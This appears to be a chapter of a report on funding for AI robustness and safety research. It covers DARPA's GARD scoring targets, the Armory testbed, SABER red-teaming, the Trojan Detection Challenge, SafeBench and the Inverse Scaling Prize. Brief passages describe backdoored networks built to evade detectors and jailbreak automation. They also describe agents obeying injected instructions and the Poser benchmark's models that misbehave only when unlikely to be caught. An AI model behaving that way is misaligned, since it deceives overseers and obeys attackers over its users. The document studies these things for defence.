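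They also listed warning signs the inventors could have checked for. For example, if an attacker may change the pixels without limit, every attack should succeed, because the attacker could replace the whole picture. If an attack still fails under those conditions, the attack is flawed, and its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

Defences are hard to validate because a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, and a single successful attack refutes that claim. This problem persisted after the 2018 defences. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an attack that cut accuracy to 0% for a defence that a top security venue had already accepted.

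### What DARPA asked for

GARD had one 12-month phase followed by two 18-month phases. DARPA wanted defences against whole classes of attack and would not fund research that dealt only with specific attacks.

DARPA divided the work into three jobs. Some teams would work on theory, such as what makes a model vulnerable and how to measure that vulnerability. Others would build defences, which DARPA called the heart of the programme. A separate team would build the testbed and supply its attacks and baseline defences, while a government evaluator devised the tests. An organisation that won an award for theory or defences could not also work on the testbed. This separation addressed a weakness of the 2018 defences, whose inventors had reported their own test results.

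DARPA required every defence team to work with still images and also with audio, video or both. The images had to come from collections on the scale of ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs, because DARPA thought much earlier work had used datasets too simple to be informative.

DARPA wanted the set S of permitted changes in the adversarial training formula to be much larger than the sets most earlier researchers had used. An attacker might put a sticker on a street sign or plant bad examples in the training data. Some attackers would know every weight in the model, and others almost nothing about it. DARPA promised at least one physical-world test in each phase.

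GARD also limited attackers to published attacks, and teams could not develop new ones to advance their research. The testbed team would add attacks as other researchers published them. This kept the funding on defence and gave every team the same attacks to defend against, but the results from 2018 suggest that published attacks were not enough to test a defence. The defences broken that year had withstood standard attacks and failed only against attacks designed for them.

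DARPA's exclusion clause ruled out work on general robustness to noise, on data theft and privacy, and on the ordinary cybersecurity of systems that use machine learning. It also excluded methods that only detect attacks, which DARPA said did not fully solve the problem, so the detector that Fuxin Li built with his Future of Life Institute grant would not have qualified on its own.

Although DARPA is a military agency, it excluded attacks on military systems and work on military datasets from GARD. It described the programme as basic research on the limits of machine learning under general assumptions about adversaries.

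The call's exclusion of noise was not entirely clear. DARPA also wrote in the call that GARD should make advanced systems robust to "the perturbations encountered in real-world operation", which seems to include snow and poor light, but did not explain how this fitted with the exclusion. A researcher who wanted to study snow could quote that sentence in a proposal, though every scored target in the call concerned accuracy under attack.

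### Two scores

DARPA's main measures of success compare four accuracies on the same task:

- **N** is the accuracy with no attack and no defence.
- **P** is the accuracy under attack with no defence.
- **B** is the accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defence.
- **M** is the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the accuracy recovered by the new defence with that recovered by the baseline defence.

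$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

DARPA set targets on both scores for the programme's defences to exceed. The DFOM target in each phase was the same for images, sound and video.

| Phase | DFOM target | DIBD target for images | DIBD target for sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

Suppose an image classifier is right 90% of the time, and an attack cuts this to 10%. The baseline defence brings accuracy back up to 40% and a new defence brings it to 58%. Then

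$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{0.58-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.6\qquad\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{0.58-0.10}{0.40-0.10}=1.6$$

The new defence meets both phase 1 targets for images but neither phase 2 target. Phase 2 requires an accuracy above 70%.

### A target that no defence could reach

DIBD has a ceiling. A defence would normally do no better under attack than the undefended model does without one, so M is at most N. If M is at most N, then M − P is at most N − P. Dividing both sides by B − P, which is positive as long as the baseline helps at all, gives

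$$\text{DIBD}\le\frac{N-P}{B-P}$$

In the example, the ceiling is 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.67, but the phase 3 target for images is 3. A defence that completely cancelled the attack would therefore miss the target. A defence that beat the unattacked accuracy would also miss it, because a DIBD above 3 requires M to be above 0.10 + 3 × 0.30 = 1.00, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

The better the baseline, the lower the maximum possible DIBD. A DIBD above 3 is possible only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, and a DIBD above 100 only if it recovers less than 1%. With N at 0.90 and P at 0.10, the phase 3 target for sound and video can be met only if the baseline is almost useless, lifting accuracy from 10% to less than 10.8%.

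DARPA had some reason to expect weak baselines for sound and video. It noted that researchers had published no attacks or defences for audio in the physical world, and that most video tools applied image methods frame by frame. But a ratio of 100 to a baseline near zero isn't much of an achievement, and a modestly better baseline would have put the target out of reach.

DARPA's example of a baseline for images was adversarial training, the strongest defence that Athalye and colleagues tested on colour photographs. It kept 47% accuracy under attack, while their undefended network scored 95% without an attack. If an attack reduces the undefended network's accuracy to zero, the highest possible score is 0.95 / 0.47, or about 2.02. Phase 2 would then require more than 94% accuracy under attack, and phase 3's target would be impossible to meet. DARPA did plan to use larger images, on which adversarial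 training was harder to get working, and a weaker baseline there might have made a score of 3 possible.

For any one test, DIBD is DFOM multiplied by the ceiling, so the two scores rank defences in the same order. DARPA wanted DIBD for comparisons between tests, since recovering half the lost accuracy is more impressive where the baseline recovers very little. This is a sensible use of the ratio, but it doesn't justify setting one target for every image test.

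Both scores vary with the sample of inputs, so the call required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the values across random samples. This wording is ambiguous. Read literally, it lets a defence pass if only the best tenth of its samples reach the target, but DARPA may well have meant that nine samples in ten should reach it.

DARPA said it would weigh the scores against other measures, such as computing resources, energy use and how much the attacker had to know, so the targets were not an automatic pass or fail. It also warned that a third quantity, N − M, could be gamed with a weak attack and a weak defence.

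DFOM can mislead in a similar way when the attack is unsuitable. Suppose a team rounds the pixels or otherwise disrupts the gradient, so that a published attack gets stuck and leaves accuracy at 88%. The DFOM is 0.78 / 0.80, or 0.975, which exceeds even the phase 3 target. If someone then writes an attack that ignores the rounding and brings accuracy back down to 10%, the DFOM falls to zero, although the defence is unchanged.

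### Who did the work

Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over as GARD's manager shortly before the research began. He said on the podcast behind the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that the programme had about 15 partners. Universities did most of the work on algorithms, and companies did most of the testing. So although DARPA ran GARD much more tightly than a philanthropist runs a grant, it still paid academics to do most of the research.

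Intel led a four-year, multimillion-dollar project with Georgia Tech on object detection. The team planned to use coherence in space, time and meaning, which roughly means that a real object should make sense in its surroundings and should not turn into something else for a single video frame.

Some of the money went to research less obviously about deception. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) acknowledges a GARD agreement officially titled "Provably Robust Deep Learning". The paper takes its name from conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst-scoring share of cases, which is a natural measure of tail risk and does not assume an attacker. One acknowledgement isn't enough to tell whether the team stretched the call to fit the subject or came to the subject through the call.

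### The testbed

GARD's most visible product was Armory, a software testbed for evaluating defences against known attacks. DARPA released it to the public, along with other tools, in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021).

The tests in Armory's *Scenarios* cover a much wider range of attacks than the faint pixel changes of earlier research. In some, an attacker tries to make software mistranscribe speech or mistake one speaker for another. Others use satellite photographs, or combine radar with ordinary images. Several use street scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, in which the attacker can fill a green rectangle with any pattern. In other tests, the attacker poisons the training data, for instance with mislabelled traffic signs. For some of the tests, Armory's developers listed adaptive attacks, which take account of the defence and so reduce the risk of relying on standard attacks.

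GARD's seventh evaluation used similar street scenes. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), the attacker could change the pixels inside the rectangle by any amount, because the rectangle took up only a small part of the scene. The evaluators pasted the patterns into finished images. The paper's own experiments instead rendered them inside the simulator, where nearby objects and the weather also affect how a pattern looks.

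The baselines in Armory differ from the one DARPA had suggested. Outside the poisoning tests, the listed baseline defences are ordinary file compression, such as JPEG for images and MP3 for speech. Compression can remove faint changes, but it does little about a large printed pattern because it leaves the picture much as it was. Athalye and colleagues had also shown how to get around this kind of preprocessing.

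Weak baselines raise the maximum possible DIBD, and in at least one test the baseline was so weak that DIBD could not be calculated. In the Dapricot test, the attacker tries to make a detector report a chosen object on a patch. The reference results in Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* show one attack succeeding 99% of the time both with no defence and with the baseline. If accuracy is the share of attacks that fail, P and B are both 0.01. B − P is then zero, so DIBD is undefined for any defence, however good.

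A second attack succeeded in 56% of cases without a defence and 61% with one, so P is 0.44 and B is 0.39. The difference might be due to chance, since there were only 100 test cases. Taken at face value, these figures give defences that help a negative DIBD and defences that harm a positive one. A defence that cut the attack's success rate to 20% would have a DIBD of 0.36 / −0.05, or −7.2. One that raised it to 66% would have a DIBD of −0.10 / −0.05, or 2, which is well above the phase 1 target, though its DFOM would be negative and so would reveal the harm.

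These are reference figures for the testbed, not results from a GARD team's new defence. They suggest that anyone scoring this test would have needed a different baseline or formula.

### Other tools, and the missing scores

GARD also paid for improvements to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an existing library of attacks and defences. Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ART had started at IBM and that GARD had "made it better". ART was for people building AI systems, while Armory was for people testing them.

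Google Research contributed a set of "test dummies", plausible-looking defences that their makers know to be broken. Researchers practise by finding out why each one fails. The dummies directly address a problem behind the 2018 results, where the inventors of the defences had mostly lacked good methods for attacking their own work.

The programme's official web page, *GARD*, lists these tools and a dataset of photographs containing printed adversarial patches. Although DARPA organised the programme around measurement, the page gives no DFOM or DIBD for any team. DARPA does not appear to have published such scores anywhere else, though it required regular technical reports that may contain them. Without the scores, nobody outside the programme can tell whether any defence recovered 30% of the lost accuracy, let alone 95%.

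Draper told the Open Source Initiative that practice was ahead of theory, and that the field had no measure of security comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. A sound theoretical foundation had been the first of GARD's three objectives. He didn't think a permanently perfect defence was possible, and compared the contest between attack and defence to cat and mouse. He hoped that developers would share tools, so that when someone invented a better defence everyone could adopt it quickly. This is a reasonable goal, but it falls short of the guarantee implied by the programme's name.

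### The handover in 2024

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the agency had given some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the US military. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* quotes him as saying that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses", but includes no supporting test results. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. The 2024 request alone exceeded the roughly $8.2 million in Open Philanthropy grants described earlier.

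Armory had started to move to another project before this. Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy* says that the company, which developed the testbed, copied the GARD version in 2023 for a CDAO project called JATIC. The company expected the copy to diverge radically from the original and planned to make it the next public release by the end of the year.

That version became *Armory-library*, which its developers offer to anyone who wants to test a model. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, recorded no changes or discussion in the old GARD repository in the 90 days to 11 August 2025. Such inactivity is normal for software that has been replaced, so it is weak evidence about whether Draper got the self-sustaining community he wanted.

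### Safety or security?

DARPA presented GARD as safety work in its publicity. The launch announcement called deception an "acute safety challenge" and quoted Hava Siegelmann, the first programme manager, as saying that machine learning must be "safe and incapable of being deceived". DARPA again described the problem as a "safety challenge" in 2021.

The call is mostly about security. In it, DARPA wrote about attackers, threat models and vulnerabilities, and its scores measure accuracy under attack but not how much harm a mistake would do. Intel described its share of the work as improving cybersecurity.

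Draper gave the best argument for connecting robustness with safety. He told the Open Source Initiative that failure was only a nuisance in most AI systems, such as those that recommend films, and he thought this helped to explain why Silicon Valley had not done more about attacks. An attack that disables a car's brakes is more serious, and he expected people to rely on AI for more and more work where failure could be dangerous.

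This is a good argument, and it doesn't require any opinion about misalignment. It is also more specific about who would get hurt and how than Open Philanthropy's reason for funding similar research. But it applies only where a system is used for a dangerous task and somebody wants to attack it. Several of Armory's tests fit, including the ones with pedestrians in simulated streets. Telling speakers apart or classifying satellite images would fit only in particular uses.

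When an interviewer asked Draper about dangerous uses of AI, he said that where to use "systems that behave as advertised" was a separate question for policymakers. GARD aimed to stop adversaries from making systems misbehave. Misalignment fits neither description, because a misaligned system doesn't behave as advertised and no adversary has caused the misbehaviour.

GARD's tests could not have detected that kind of fault either, even though they allowed much larger changes than earlier tests did. In the street scenes, the attacker changes only the green rectangle, and the cars and pedestrians stay where they are, just as small pixel changes leave the coin in place in CoinRun. GARD was security research that mattered for safety in some uses. DARPA's publicity was fair about the car and the stop sign but too broad for the programme as a whole.

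### Backdoors and battlefields

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a parallel programme on backdoors called TrojAI. Its researchers worked on software that checks finished models for planted backdoors. GARD overlapped with TrojAI because DARPA encouraged GARD's defence teams to address backdoors from poisoned data, but DARPA would not have funded a method that only detected attacks.

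DARPA took up deceptive inputs again in March 2025 with a call named Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) explained that researchers had mostly shown attacks on AI in laboratories, where they controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings. Nobody knew how well the same attacks would work against a moving vehicle in bad weather.

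DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) lifts two of GARD's main restrictions by funding people to invent attacks and to work on military systems. They supply techniques to a government red team, which plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The red team starts without passwords or model weights. It may break into a vehicle's computers to alter the AI model but may not simply take over the steering, because that would reveal nothing about the AI.

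DARPA planned two exercises, each with four experiments over nine months. In one, the red team would try to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the other, it would try to make drones fail their missions. A score would combine an attack's effect with its cost and the time it took. Lost speed and failed missions are closer to real harm than a percentage of mislabelled images, though the harm is to a military operation.

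Proposals for SABER were due by 6 May 2025, the year before DARPA joined NSF in the AI Forge call. DARPA expected to make several awards for attack techniques and one for combining them into a toolkit. SABER funding was limited to procurement contracts and more flexible agreements called other transactions, whereas GARD had also allowed grants, the form of funding universities know best.

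## Safety prizes and competitions, 2021 to 2025

DARPA paid selected teams to work towards its targets. Prize organisers in the same period let almost anyone compete and paid only the winners. Most of them took their categories from one paper. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided the subject into four problems:

- Robustness means withstanding attackers, unusual situations and "Black Swans", which are rare and extreme events.
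- Monitoring means detecting misuse and discovering what a model can do that nobody expected, including any backdoors.
- Alignment means building models that represent hard-to-specify human values and pursue them safely.
- Systemic safety means using machine learning against wider dangers to AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

Robustness in this sense covers both the attackers DARPA focused on and conditions such as snow, which DARPA left out. It even includes what Hendrycks and colleagues called competent errors, such as when a digital assistant can book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. The CoinRun agent made this kind of mistake.

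In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues rated each problem from one to three for importance, neglect and tractability. Adversarial robustness got the lowest mark for neglect, because it was already among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Two alignment problems, clarifying human values and avoiding unintended consequences, got the highest mark for neglect and the lowest for tractability. Prize organisers need a clear winner, so they are likely to pass over problems like these.

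### The case for measuring safety

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for ordinary machine learning researchers, who they believed accepted that safety mattered but often did not know what to work on or how to make progress. They wanted many of these researchers to start soon, citing a defence report which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. Safety methods also need years of scrutiny because flaws can go unnoticed for that long, as one did in a published proof of the four colour theorem.

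The competition organisers asked for new benchmarks, standard tests that let researchers compare models by score. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, later argued for measurement more bluntly. It opened a call for benchmark ideas with a paraphrase of Lord Kelvin, "If you cannot measure it, you cannot improve it", and wrote on its SafeBench winners' page that metrics drive the field. On this view, a researcher who would never join a debate about superintelligence might still try to beat a published score.

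The 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues also contains the main objection, Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. One of the paper's examples is academics who chase publication statistics at the expense of useful research.

The Center for AI Safety's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* offered $50,000 to $100,000 for each winning idea, and up to $500,000 in all. Entrants needed to submit only a short write-up. The money was to come through the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a commenter on the announcement later reported that the organisers had cancelled the competition, probably for lack of funding.

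### Paying authors to explain the danger

The ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, invited papers on the same four problems. The workshop offered $100,000, according to the ML Safety Newsletter, half for the best papers and half for papers that discussed how their research would reduce catastrophic or existential risks from AI. The organisers wanted these discussions to engage with existing arguments about such risks.

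The second $50,000 paid for the explanation missing from most of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, of how the research would make AI safer.

This could have encouraged relabelling, since a robustness researcher could add a few pages about existential risk to a finished paper. But the judges could at least read the argument and reject a bad one.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed a contest in which some researchers would plant backdoors and others would look for them. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the version they ran at NeurIPS 2022. Open Philanthropy provided $50,000 in prizes for the top three teams in each track. Winners had to share their methods, code and models. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted entries.

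In the main track, entrants received trained image classifiers and had to identify which ones contained a trojan. The organisers built 3,000 networks and divided them equally into training, validation and test sets. Half had a trojan, which made the network give one fixed answer whenever a trigger appeared. The trigger was either a small random patch or a random pattern blended into the whole image. To make the trojans hard to find, the organisers started from clean networks and adjusted them while penalising any departure from typical clean networks.

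Entrants could train a detector on the labelled networks and could use ordinary images, but they never saw a trigger. For each test network they submitted a number, with higher numbers meaning more suspicious. The organisers scored these numbers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which leaving ties aside is

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{\text{pairs where the trojaned network gets the higher number}}{\text{all pairs of one trojaned and one clean network}}$$

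If two trojaned networks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the trojaned network scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives about 50%. *Trojan Detection Challenge* allowed only five submissions on the test set, which made it hard to find the answers by trial and error.

The best existing detector scored 73.7%, and the winning team scored 99.98%. The 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks form 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, so the winning team put about 50 pairs in the wrong order.

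The winning team, from the online trading company Exness, calculated simple statistics of the weights in each layer and trained simple models on them. Mazeika and colleagues took this as good news for defenders, because it suggests that it is hard to plant a trojan without detectably changing the weights. But the team had 1,000 labelled examples that the organisers had made in the same way as the test networks. A company checking a downloaded model wouldn't have such examples from the attacker. The detector may have learned to recognise the organisers' method rather than trojans in general, which would be much less useful.

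In another track, entrants received networks that all had trojans and had to predict the location and shape of each trigger. Their score was the area where the predicted and true triggers overlapped, divided by the total area the two covered. The best team scored 28.4%. Entrants could tell almost perfectly whether a network had hidden behaviour, but they were still bad at working out what would set it off.

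The organisers also ran a track for attackers, who built trojaned networks to evade three existing detectors. The best entry cut the highest detection score to 49.3%. The organisers then used one of the top three methods to make new networks for a final round, and two teams scored 100% at detecting the trojans. Like the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, these trojans had worked only against methods their makers already knew.

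The scoring of the attackers' track was flawed because it gave entrants credit for pushing a detector below 50%. A detector at 30% is still useful, since reversing its answers brings it up to 70%. Entrants exploited this on two of the three detectors. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winners still beat the baseline trojans after accounting for this flaw.

The organisers repeated the challenge in 2023 with large language models. One track again involved planted trojans, and detecting these counts as monitoring under the 2021 definitions. In the other, entrants developed automated ways to make a model produce harmful output that its developers had trained it to refuse, which tests adversarial robustness.

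### SafeBench

The Center for AI Safety returned to benchmarks with SafeBench, which opened in March 2024 with $250,000 from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The rules kept the four categories but renamed "systemic safety" to "safety applications". Entrants had to separate safety clearly from general capabilities, so that the prize would not encourage more powerful AI. The four judges included Hendrycks and Zico Kolter, one of Open Philanthropy's robustness grantees.

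Benchmarks released before the prize launched were ineligible, but a team could enter a paper published afterwards and win for a benchmark it would have built anyway.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 entries and eight winners. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to evaluate. Researchers have since studied whether such benchmarks measure safety at all. The table sorts the winners by the 2021 definitions, which place hazardous capabilities and backdoors under monitoring.

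| Benchmark | Prize | What it tests | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether a model can solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises | Monitoring |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether an AI agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data | Robustness |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How well various backdoor attacks work on language models | Monitoring |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether an agent can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications | Monitoring |
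| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether tricks that defeat a text model's safeguards also work on models that accept images | Robustness |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether a detector can identify models that misbehave only when detection is unlikely | Monitoring |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its circumstances | Monitoring |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether a model can correct mistakes in biology laboratory protocols | Monitoring |

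Robustness drew the most entries of any category, according to the Center for AI Safety, but won two of the eight prizes and $70,000 of the $250,000. BackdoorLLM measures how vulnerable models are, so it could also count as robustness, which would raise the total to three prizes and $120,000. Other borderline cases could count as alignment or safety applications. The Center considered all four categories well represented among the winners.

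Three of the winners, Cybench, CVE-Bench and BioLP-bench, measure potentially dangerous abilities, so a higher score may mean a more dangerous model. They do not clearly meet the rule about separating safety from capabilities, unless measuring a dangerous capability counts as measuring safety. Cybench was still useful, since the US and UK government AI safety institutes and the AI company Anthropic had already used it to test leading models.

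Poser comes closest to testing for misalignment. It trained 324 pairs of language models to choose actions in role-play scenarios. One model in each pair always behaves well, and the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught. A detector has to tell them apart using only their internal workings. Its answers can be scored because the misbehaviour was planted, as the trojans were in the trojan challenge. Poser also shares that challenge's weakness, since a detector that finds planted misbehaviour may miss misbehaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training.

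### Tasks that larger models do worse on

The Inverse Scaling Prize instead sought tasks on which language models get worse as they grow (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). These models are trained to predict text, so when people want something else from them, a model that is better at prediction may do worse at the task. The prize was therefore about flaws in what developers train models to do, which is closer to misalignment than most robustness research is.

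Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions, an argument for the task's importance, and graphs showing the trend on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then tried the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid people to check the answers. Without this check, an entrant could have produced inverse scaling by marking right answers as wrong.

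The organisers offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. They received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, but no second or grand prizes. Many tasks showed the trend, but none showed convincingly enough that the failure would matter in the real world. The prizes totalled $55,000 out of a possible $250,000.

McKenzie and colleagues suggested four causes:

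- A model may prefer text it has memorised to its instructions. When asked for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", larger models were more likely to choose "fonder".
- It may imitate human mistakes, such as errors in logic.
- It may do an easier task that resembles the real one. Some larger models asked to round to two significant figures rounded to two decimal places instead.
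- It may learn the wrong lesson from correct examples. In one task, every example of a good bet also happened to win, and larger models then approved of a bad bet that had paid off.

McKenzie and colleagues compared the third and fourth causes to goal misgeneralisation, the failure that the CoinRun agent illustrates. A small model can do neither the real task nor the easier one, so it scores near chance, while a larger model does the easier task well instead of the real one and scores below chance.

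An even larger model may succeed at the real task. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 tasks recovered in sufficiently large models. McKenzie and colleagues count seven but note that on three of these, Google's largest PaLM model still did worse than its smallest. One worked example in the prompt made every trend flat or U-shaped.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did well on the logic task and judged the bets perfectly, but it did worse than every GPT-3 model on the memorised quotations. In another task, medium-sized models could repeat a sentence that contained a command, but larger ones began to obey the command instead. McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to persist, and AgentDojo later won a SafeBench prize for testing it in AI agents.

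### What prizes buy

Prize organisers can withhold money when results are not good enough, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did with most of its fund. Prizes are also cheap for funders. The trojan challenge cost its funder about $700 for each of the 70 teams that submitted an entry, and most of those teams earned nothing. The whole SafeBench fund was smaller than several of Open Philanthropy's individual robustness grants.

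Some evidence suggests that prizes reach people who would not apply for grants. A trading company is an unlikely grant applicant, and one Inverse Scaling winner entered anonymously as "The Floating Droid". But three of the eight SafeBench winners had co-authors whom Open Philanthropy had already supported: Percy Liang and Dan Boneh on Cybench, Florian Tramèr on AgentDojo, and Chaowei Xiao on JailBreakV. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* shows that a winning team can include both unlikely grant applicants and established researchers. Cybench's co-creator was a law student who worked with established research groups at Stanford.

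The evidence is mixed for the objection that prizes reward whatever is easy to score. SafeBench made ease of evaluation a criterion, and the trojan challenge accidentally rewarded attackers for exploiting its scoring formula. But the Inverse Scaling judges turned down measurable results that they thought weren't important enough, and the workshop gave prizes for arguments, which no formula can score.

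It is hard to tell whether prizes keep people in the field, because no organiser appears to have published figures on what entrants did next. A three-year grant can support a graduate student for most of a doctorate, whereas a prize winner has no obligation to continue. Research on the question behind the Inverse Scaling Prize did continue after the contest. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) builds on the prize's findings with new tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason for longer before answering.

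## The NSF programme on safe learning-enabled systems, from 2023

The safety prizes offered at most a few hundred thousand dollars each. In February 2023 NSF offered $20 million for research on safe learning-enabled systems, half of it for that year and half for 2024. Learning-enabled systems are systems that contain machine learning, such as self-driving cars.

NSF ran the programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money. A forum post, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, reports that the announcement followed a year of negotiation. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to researchers, nearly as much as its 15 direct grants for adversarial robustness combined. If this grant was the whole philanthropic contribution, the US government was to pay the remaining three-quarters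 of the $20 million.

### An engineers' phrase

Philanthropists used the term "AI safety", while "learning-enabled" came from engineers who work on cyber-physical systems, such as cars, drones and power grids, in which software controls physical equipment. Rajeev Alur organised a meeting of the programme's researchers and invited guests in Philadelphia, and the resulting *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes how engineers in this field have traditionally thought about safety. They define a set of safe states, for example every position in which a drone is clear of the ceiling, and then show that the controller keeps the machine within that set.

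This becomes very difficult once the controller relies on a neural network that reads camera images, because nobody can write an equation for everything the camera might see. The phrase "learning-enabled" suits such a machine, which engineers understand except for a learned part that they cannot fully analyse.

DARPA used the phrase "learning-enabled" before NSF's call did. Its Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, funded methods of assuring learning-enabled cyber-physical systems, first at the design stage and then continually during operation. Evidence from the design stage isn't enough for such systems, because their surroundings can change and they may keep learning.

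The phrase "learning-enabled" also appears in NSF's grants for cyber-physical systems. On CPS-VO, an online hub for the field, *Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems* describes a project on machines that adapt to unfamiliar situations, and *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* describes another, whose examples range from self-driving cars to wearable medical devices.

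People working on assurance could treat AI safety as one of several sources of useful methods. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), a review from the month before NSF's call, includes the five accident problems of Amodei and colleagues but warns that AI safety methods will not be enough on their own. So the title NSF and Open Philanthropy chose for their programme put a philanthropist's worry about advanced AI under the name of an existing field with its own methods and test vehicles.

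### What NSF counted as safety

NSF wrote in the call that safety requires more than better accuracy. A system must also be robust to extreme events and be monitored for anomalous or unsafe behaviour, including after release. Robustness in this sense mostly concerns tail risk and distribution shift.

NSF also wanted an "end-to-end" guarantee covering the whole system, not only the learned part. A pedestrian detector that misses one video frame in 100 may be harmless in a car that checks 30 frames a second before deciding whether to brake, but it could be deadly if all its misses involve the same person.

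NSF conceded that proving safety for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible", so it accepted evidence from systematically generated test data, provided the data came from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" operating environments.

In the introduction to the call, NSF listed behaviours that developers must prevent. These included obvious failures, such as crashes and wrong predictions, and silent ones, such as reporting unjustified confidence on unfamiliar data and "competently achieving unintended objectives". The last is a fair description of the CoinRun agent, and of misalignment in general. Interpretability was also eligible, because NSF said that safety may "in some instances" require new methods for reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find behaviour that outside testing would miss.

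But these mentions are brief. NSF's list of notions of safety included robustness, reliability amid uncertainty, resilience to tail risks, safe generalisation to new domains and reliability under human error, but not unintended objectives. The list was open-ended, so researchers could have proposed a project on misalignment, but they would have had to justify it from half a sentence in the introduction. Language models also qualified indirectly, as "foundational learning-based systems" that people might later apply in many domains.

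NSF said the programme would succeed if future developers could explain informally why a system was safe to deploy in unpredictable surroundings, and could support the explanation with rigorous evidence that the system met a precise specification. This aim is more sensible than some of DARPA's targets for GARD, which no defence could reach, but nobody can judge whether it has been met when a three-year grant ends.

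### What NSF would not fund

Two of NSF's exclusions covered projects that applied existing machine learning methods without considering safety characteristics such as tail risk, and projects that studied learning-enabled systems without also focusing on their safety.

The third was more demanding, and ruled out work that increases safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures. Suppose one team raises a pedestrian detector's accuracy from 97% to 99%. Another leaves the accuracy at 97% but teaches the detector to recognise most of the cases it is likely to get wrong, so that the car slows down. The first team may prevent just as many accidents, but only the second clearly qualifies. The clause resembles the Future of Life Institute's refusal in 2015 to fund more capable AI, and has a similar purpose, since people will pay for accuracy anyway. Whether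 the clause excludes a project depends largely on the meaning of "primarily" and on how the applicant describes the work.

The last exclusion in the call ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, which was GARD's subject. NSF gave no reason for this in the call, but it may have excluded the topic because it has a separate programme for security research. It is odd that Open Philanthropy co-sponsored a call that excluded the topic of its own direct robustness grants, one of which it had made the month before.

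The exclusion covers only defence against a hostile person, so researchers may still search for the worst case as a way of testing. NSF later funded a University of Virginia project with "Adversarial scenarios" in its title. Its researchers assume no attacker. They look for rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software to prevent the failure from recurring. The search resembles the inner part of adversarial training, except that the set S contains traffic scenes instead of small changes to pixels.

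### Four compulsory sections and two imaginary applicants

Every applicant had 15 pages to describe the project, including the four compulsory sections. Comparing how two hypothetical teams would fill in these sections shows whom they favoured. One team works on an indoor delivery drone, and the other on a chatbot that answers medical questions.

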